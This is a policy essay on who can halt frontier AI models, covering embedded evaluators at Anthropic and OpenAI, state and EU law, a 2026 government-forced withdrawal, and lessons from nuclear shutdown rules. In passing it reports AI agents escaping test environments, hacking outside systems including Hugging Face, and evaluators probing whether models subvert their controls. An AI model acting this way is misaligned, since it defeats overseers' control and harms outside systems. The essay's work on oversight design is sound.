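| Outside party | What it can see | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | Report to the company's board |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Publish some findings |
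| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and the company's tests of them | Publish, but only about released models |
| Apollo Research and METR, at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring | Publish, with redactions |
| METR, at Anthropic | Close to what the company's own risk assessors see | Publish, with redactions |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, incident reports and some confidential summaries | Fine the developer |
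| US government, over GPT-5.6 | Details not public | Delay general release, by request |
| European Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Forbid the model on the EU market |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Details not public | Force a withdrawal through export controls |

Outsiders who know a lot about a model do not necessarily have the power to stop its release. METR perhaps knows more about these models than any other outsider, but it cannot delay a release.

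### METR at Anthropic

In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which he called the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with this kind of access. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

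Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, computers and access to internal tools, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the redaction seems justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

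In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement about the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

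An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under worse terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company cut nothing. The reviewers had seen only an internal version of the Risk Report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence for its conclusions, but that evidence is harder to publish.

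In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies, along with information on how each company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. This is the right design for internal deployment, which a pre-release check misses. The companies again approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

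Publishing an evaluation can put pressure on a company even when it doesn't stop a model. Five days after METR published its doubts about the July models, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold. METR's review may have hastened the disclosure, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its duties to investors may have mattered more.

In September, before Anthropic had published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it lacked independence and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have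 to withdraw from an audit.

METR has contradicted Anthropic in public on an important question, which weakens the complaint that METR isn't independent. The complaint that it lacks authority still holds, because Anthropic's decision stands when the two disagree. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does.

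### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company that analyses what happens inside models. None of the published terms amounts to employee-like access.

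Apollo Research's assignment is the longest of those with a published length. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

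Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

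Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with employees who contact the assessors but are not on a pre-approved list, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen over time.

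Access to staff matters because test results may not show that a company ignored a warning. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have heard of those warnings.

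By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If so, Apollo's reports could be inconclusive, and readers would need to avoid treating "found no evidence" as reassurance.

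According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

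Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about it. This gap matters because the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was also an internal model. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's October 2025 terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Transluce's findings could therefore lead the committee to stop a release, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and Transluce cannot make it act.

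METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run but isn't free to investigate across the company. It comes closer to having that freedom at Anthropic. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

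### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits developers of frontier models to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
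2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The first layer covers training as well as release, which is more than many company policies do. But the accord contains no capability threshold, and an auditor who finds the controls inadequate can only tell the board. The board committee is supposed to make sure staff fix the problem, but none of the four layers requires the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

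No one enforces the accord either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Both embedded-evaluator programmes fit the accord's third layer, so signatories will probably find it harder to drop outside evaluation altogether, but the accord does much less to settle how good that evaluation must be.

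### California and New York: fines for broken promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and respond to catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

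SB 53 lets developers decide how to respond to an unacceptable risk. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company's promise to halt could therefore become legally binding if it is part of the framework the company adopts under the law. OpenAI has a separate document on its legal duties, so a court might have to decide how much of its Preparedness Framework counts.

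One weakness is that a developer can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so its promise is binding only until it decides to change it. The other is that the penalty is small, since $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties. If a stop would cost more than that, the company would save money by breaking its promise, apart from the damage to its reputation.

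An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It would also have required developers to be able to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. From January 2027, the amended law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation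 and $3 million for later ones. A dedicated state office will oversee developers but will have no power to order a model off the market.

### The European Union: a power to withdraw models

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal stop-condition. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these requirements, and most leading developers, but not Meta, have signed at least its safety chapter.

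Under the code, a developer defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, including a safety margin, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it, and then assess the risk again before going ahead. The developer still chooses the threshold and makes the first judgement about whether the model has crossed it.

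The European Commission can overrule that judgement. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, which, unlike California's penalty, is enough to influence a launch decision.

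The Commission may investigate Anthropic and OpenAI first, over the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

These cases will test how early in a model's life the law applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the tests. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but signatories to the code are expected to manage risk throughout a model's life, including its development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could stop Europeans from buying a model but would have no authority over the tests in which the model is most likely to do damage.

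### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Judging by the dates, these were probably Claude Fable 5, which had been released to the public days earlier, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

An executive order that month had instead called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was still a licensing system in practice.

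Export-control law is poorly suited to stopping a developer from training a dangerous model or using it to build another, because it concerns who receives the technology. Congress meant it to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign governments and other foreign users. The department can require a licence by writing to a single company, without making a public rule. A restriction on foreign users can also apply to foreign staff inside the United States, and it can easily become a general restriction if a company serves customers everywhere and cannot quickly tell which are foreign.

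Of the parts of a stop-condition, only the action and the decider are clear in this case: the department ordered Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic could not waive the order, which made it more binding than anything in the company's own policy. But Anthropic had no published threshold from which it could know beforehand which capability or test result would lead to a withdrawal, so this was a stop without a tripwire in the proper sense. Officials may have had a private threshold, or they may have reacted to something particular about these models.

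The restart is just as hard to assess, because no published rule set out what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a new safeguard, a passed test or a political agreement had led to the restart, and only the first two would show that the models had become safer or had been safe all along. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework.

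The 13-day limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, while two of Anthropic's models were still unavailable because of a government order. The government only asked OpenAI to limit the release, and OpenAI agreed, but the recent order against a rival gave the request more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. The model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the government was asking for caution at a level where the company's own framework did not call for a halt. As with Anthropic, the criteria for the government's reported clearance are not public.

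Both interventions worked in the narrow sense that the companies complied within days. But they lasted less than three weeks, far less than the four to seven months by which leading open-weight models trail on cyber tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a government would keep a model off the market for half a year while foreign developers caught up.

### Proposals for a defined power to block

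Several proposals would replace such improvised orders with a procedure. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025) argued that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, pointing to food and medicines, where manufacturers do not have the last word on safety. It recommended that governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds as well as check them, and that plans for a model approaching a threshold include refusing its release. It also recommended wide safety margins, because measurements of risk are so uncertain.

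The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would give the government a narrower power. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests, unless Congress later passed a stronger law.

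Amodei has supported a government power to block dangerous models since June. The five principles he set out in November include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period, which, unlike the June order, would restrict internal use. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and does not think compliance should protect a company from being sued for careless harm.

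Any such law would have to set the burden of proof. As with a safety-case gate, that choice could determine whether the power stops almost every model or almost none. One compromise would be to let the agency impose a short delay based on modest evidence, but require stronger evidence for each extension.

### Objections to a power to block

The June case is also a good argument against giving officials this power. An administration could use it to punish a company it disliked or to favour another. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. That does not show that the June order was politically motivated, but nobody can rule that out without knowing the grounds for it. However, the government already has this power, with few safeguards, because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for rule-making and judicial review. A statute with published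 thresholds, written reasons, time limits and a right of appeal would be an improvement. It would also have to restrict the use of export controls for the same purpose, or officials could bypass it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of why a model is dangerous could help an attacker work out what to ask it. But an agency can publish its threshold, its decision and the type of evidence behind it, and let judges or vetted experts see the rest. METR's list of the evidence it could not discuss shows that an account with gaps is still useful. The administration's refusal to describe its framework is far more secretive than this danger requires.

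Governments may also lack the expertise to evaluate models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need skills suited to the system they examine, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She added that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. An agency that tested a model without that software could therefore clear a dangerous product.

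Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap if they reported to an agency as well as to the public. Officials with the power to act would then hear from the outsiders who know most. But companies would be warier of letting evaluators in, since speaking frankly to them could lead to a government order. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

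Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to work for them or know people who do. Newman and colleagues doubt that cross-industry initiatives count as independent when the leading developers provide almost all their money. Public funding, bans on holding shares and waiting periods before changing jobs would help, and Anthropic already says that evaluators should not own equity in companies they assess. These measures would not help with a government that wants its own companies to win. An administration that tells developers to police themselves may have the power to stop a model but seldom want to use it.

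Finally, developers could move abroad. The EU partly avoids this problem because its rules apply to any company that offers a model in its market, wherever the company is based. Moving a leading developer's staff and data centres would also take much longer than a stop of a few weeks. A developer facing years of restrictions would have more reason to move, or to skip the European market. If it skipped that market, Europeans couldn't buy the model, but an agent that escaped during testing in California could still break into their computers.

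## Nuclear power: shutdown rules and the bodies that enforce them

The operator of an American nuclear reactor knows in advance which faults would force a shutdown, how many hours it would have to carry one out and which repairs would let it continue operating. No published rule gave Anthropic this kind of information before the US government made it withdraw two models in June 2026. A reactor's limits are part of its licence, so an operator breaks the law if it ignores them and needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change them. The NRC opened in 1975. Its predecessor had drawn sharp criticism for promoting nuclear power while also regulating its safety, according to *Regulating the NRC* (Schaefer, 2002).

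Nuclear shutdown rules have survived half a century of commercial pressure, some better than others. Limits that an instrument can check have generally held, but officials have found it much easier to postpone a shutdown when the case for it depended on their own judgement of uncertain evidence.

### How a licence stops a reactor

A new reactor starts up in stages. The operator loads the fuel, runs tests at very low power, then raises the power in steps and checks at each one that the plant behaves as its designers predicted. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, this took more than nine months, from October 2022 to July 2023.

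From then on, the reactor moves up and down through six modes. The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a template that each plant adapts, define them roughly as follows:

| Mode | State of the reactor |
|---|---|
| 1. Power operation | Above 5 percent of full power |
| 2. Startup | Chain reaction running or close to it, at no more than 5 percent of full power |
| 3. Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, cooling water at 350°F (177°C) or more |
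| 4. Hot shutdown | Cooling water between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5. Cold shutdown | Cooling water at 200°F (93°C) or less |
| 6. Refuelling | Lid of the reactor vessel at least partly unbolted |

Each mode has its "limiting conditions for operation", minimum requirements such as a number of working pumps. An operator generally may not enter a higher mode without meeting its conditions, with exceptions such as after a risk assessment. The rule does not prevent an operator from moving to a lower mode to shut down the reactor. Staged release of AI could work the same way, with developers needing evidence to widen access to a model but never permission to narrow it.

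When a piece of safety equipment fails, the operator usually has a fixed time to repair it. The NRC explained in 1980 that plants have backups so that one failure cannot disable a safety system, and that the clock limits how long a plant may run without a backup. If the operator misses the deadline and has no further instructions, or if the licence has no instructions for that fault, a default timetable applies. For a problem discovered at 8 a.m. on a Monday, it would run like this:

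| Deadline | Hours after discovery | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 1 | Begun the shutdown |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 7 | Stopped the chain reaction (mode 3) |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | 13 | Cooled the water below 350°F (mode 4) |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | 37 | Cooled the water to 200°F or less (mode 5) |

If the operator fixes the problem at noon on Monday, it can call off the shutdown. The default matters most for faults that nobody foresaw, because the reactor shuts down without anyone having to agree to it. AI companies have no equivalent default. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a fault its thresholds did not cover, its staff had to choose to do so.

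The NRC also treats a missed test as a failed one. An operator may run a test late by up to a quarter of the usual interval, so a weekly test can be up to 42 hours late. After that, it must declare the equipment out of order unless it reasonably expects the equipment to pass, in which case it gets more time to run the test. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under its original policy, the only consequence was a disclosure.

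One limiting condition applies when a reactor behaves differently than predicted, even if the difference isn't dangerous. Before each fuel cycle, engineers predict the core's reactivity, a measure of how readily it sustains a chain reaction. If the measured value differs from the prediction by more than 1 percent, the operator has seven days to re-examine the design and safety analysis and set any restrictions the plant needs. If the operator doesn't finish in time, it must stop the chain reaction within another six hours. AI developers also forecast what their next model will be able to do. A similar rule would require them to interrupt training when a model did much better than forecast, even if it was still below every danger threshold.

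### Stops that need no decision

Some dangers develop too fast for a timetable measured in hours. In a typical Westinghouse plant, the cooling water is normally kept at about 2,235 pounds per square inch. At about 2,385, well below the safety limit of 2,735, the protection system trips the reactor automatically. The trip cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. A failure of the magnets' power supply also stops the reactor this way.

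Several sensors measure each quantity, and reactors are commonly set to shut down when any two of four sensors detect a problem. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real problem. If one alarm were enough, the chance of a false shutdown would be about 1 in 25. Requiring two alarms reduces it to about 1 in 1,700, and the chance of missing a real problem is about 1 in 250,000. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. A developer could combine AI capability tests in the same way, but tests that rely on the same weak prompting would tend to fail together.

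An automatic trip suits AI best where software can detect the trigger directly, such as a connection from a test environment to a network it should not be able to reach. When one of OpenAI's agents escaped this way in September 2026, people still had to act on the alert. A trip would have cut off the agent before anyone investigated. No instrument measures the ability to automate research as directly.

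### Waivers and amendments

Shutting down a reactor carries some risk, because it changes temperatures and pressures and may require the equipment that has failed. The NRC can therefore choose not to enforce a deadline for a short time if the operator asks and shows that running a little longer adds no net radiological risk. These waivers weaken the rule, but the NRC, not the operator, decides whether to grant them, and it records its reasons.

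The NRC also relaxes the rules permanently. In one notice, it offered plants a model application for extending the time allowed to repair part of a containment cooling system from 72 hours to seven days. The NRC (2007) invited comment on letting operators make short repairs without taking the reactor all the way down to the shutdown mode the licence had required. Groups of plant owners had proposed that change, which shows how much the industry influences its own limits. But they had to make their case in public and persuade a regulator first, whereas Anthropic can change its policy without outside approval.

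### Davis-Besse: the order that nobody issued

The licence works less well when the evidence of danger is indirect. In 2000 and 2001, operators of four reactors found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC worried most about cracks running around a nozzle, because the nozzle could then blow out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) describes what happened next.

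In August 2001 the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 reactors of the same general type. It ranked the reactors by how many years of full-power operation each was from the condition of Oconee 3, where some of the worst cracks had appeared. It asked the operators of the 12 reactors at greatest risk to inspect them by 31 December or justify waiting. This resembles the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett propose for AI, but the NRC could tell which reactors were similar enough to be at risk because it knew how the damage developed with age and temperature. Nobody yet understands dangerous AI capabilities that well.

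By mid-November only the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was still resisting an inspection by the end of the year. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer had all turned out to have cracks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December, and the agency's lawyers and senior managers cleared it. The official responsible wrote that running the plant past that date without an inspection was "unacceptable".

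On 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked what it could offer to avoid it. The company replied the same day, offering to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if necessary. NRC staff met the next day and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people wanted the order. The second vote was only on whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC dropped the order.

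The second question put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to stop. Under the draft order, FirstEnergy had to show the plant was safe, and it had not done so. In the second vote, staff who wanted a shutdown had to believe an accident was likely within about seven weeks, which hardly anyone could have argued. AI companies could make the same switch when they review a model near a threshold, by asking "Do we expect a disaster this quarter?" instead of "Can we rule out that this is dangerous?" The two questions lead to very different decisions on the same evidence.

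The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding any. NRC staff thought a leak likely but were reluctant to act without proof. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could provide the proof. The plant's instruments could not confirm such a small leak. FirstEnergy later estimated the most damaging one at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the licence's limit for leakage from unknown sources.

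A numerical risk threshold did not help either. NRC staff estimated a 1-in-50 chance each year that a nozzle would fail and a 1-in-370 chance that the failure would damage the core. Together, these gave a 1-in-18,500 chance of core damage each year, more than five times the level above which the NRC would generally refuse a permanent change to a licence. For the extra seven weeks alone, the estimate was 1 in 200,000, ten times the guideline for a temporary relaxation. The NRC said it had accepted much higher temporary risks elsewhere. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for shutdown decisions and no method for weighing risk estimates against other considerations, so each official could give the figure as much weight as they liked. Davis-Besse suggests that the numerical thresholds critics often ask for in AI frameworks would have little effect unless the rules also specified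 what happens when an estimate exceeds them.

The inspection in early 2002 found cracks in five of the 69 nozzles. During repairs, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had broken and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

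The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it had informally come to demand absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman rejected both findings in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He pointed out that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the August letter had allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, so he considered it unfair to judge them by it.

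Meserve was right about the cracks, and the extra weeks probably added little to corrosion that had developed over years. But an inspection is also meant to find problems that nobody has predicted, so accurate predictions about the cracks were a weak reason to delay one. The NRC's risk estimate had also left out corrosion. Meserve's claim that cost did not matter is harder to check because the NRC wrote down no reasons at the time and sent FirstEnergy its explanation a year later, a failure he conceded.

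The NRC gave way in negotiation, although it had undoubted power to shut the plant. It may not even have needed the order. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have shut the plant voluntarily if the NRC had called to say it was still unconvinced.

Close access did not help much either. NRC inspectors worked at the plant and saw signs of the problem, including air monitors clogged with boric acid, but did not understand them. The NRC had also inspected the plant less often because of its reputation as a good performer. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC about past inspections. Evaluators embedded at AI companies could also misunderstand warning signs or be misled by employees. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the agency disagreed.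 The NRC (2004) had already complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance.

### Peach Bottom and the industry's own inspectors

Nuclear operators also police each other. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the change that followed, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

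INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

The companies accept this because an accident at one can harm them all. One serious accident anywhere would be disastrous for the whole industry, as the engineer Vicki Bier put it in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. US law also gives each company a financial reason to care how well the others are run. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owner of every other reactor must help pay, at more than $150 million per reactor.

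Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, shows the system's strength and its limits. The main available account of INPO's private findings comes from Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns against nuclear hazards, so its selection is not neutral. The group reports that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. Its *Peach Bottom Chronology* records a later evaluation that listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that nothing would improve until the company's leader personally accepted the need for change.

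The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had known for more than two years that the Peach Bottom plant was in trouble, but it had no power to close it, and the plant kept running. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down both reactors after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Three Mile Island Alert, operators had also played video games and fought with rubber bands.

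Peer pressure became more effective after the reactors were shut down. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, also by Three Mile Island Alert, quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In October 1987, INPO found little evidence that senior management had taken responsibility and pressed the company to change its leadership. Early in 1988, the chief executive retired and the president resigned. The first reactor restarted in 1989, about two years after the shutdown order.

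The NRC, not INPO, could stop the reactors, but it would have found it hard to choose the company's managers. INPO could press for new managers, and its pressure worked best when the company was losing money every day and needed the industry's support to restart. An INPO for AI without an agency behind it would have to press for changes without that leverage, as INPO did before the shutdown in March 1987.

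Regulators can also trust the industry's own inspectors too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". An AI agency with few experts of its own would be tempted to do the same.

### Fukushima: warnings under study

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and within an hour a tsunami had knocked out the power for the cooling systems. All three cores melted. Stopping work on a dangerous AI model also leaves some danger, though a milder one, because the developer still has to protect the model from theft.

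The plant's owner, TEPCO, had evidence that its defences were too low. A government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 TEPCO used that warning to calculate a possible wave of up to 15.7 metres. The plant's main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and its defences were designed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the method and did not raise its defences in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure four days before the 2011 earthquake.

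An independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulator and the company had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest of the kind that the United States had tried to end in 1975. Japan set up a more independent regulator in September 2012.

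The warning looks clearer now than it did in 2008, when experts disagreed about the method. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2025. Even with the scientific dispute unsettled, it was clear that the plant needed some protection while the study went on. TEPCO could have made its backup generators and electrical rooms watertight for far less than the cost of a sea wall.

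Asking for more research is an easy way to postpone a stop, because the request sounds responsible and may be responsible. A rule can limit the harm from the delay by requiring temporary safeguards from the day a credible warning arrives. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4.

### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

The American regulator, the NRC, has recently lost some of its independence. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, in which he ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also criticised the agency in the order for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of caution. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said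 he had been given no cause. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

E&E News reported that July that a representative of the administration's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the energy or defence departments. Another order created a programme under which companies could build test reactors through the Department of Energy without an NRC licence, with the aim of having three running by 4 July 2026. When federal funding lapsed, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued essential health and safety work and selected other tasks. Those tasks included work under Executive Order 14300, according to a notice on the NRC's web page about the Davis-Besse repairs, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*.

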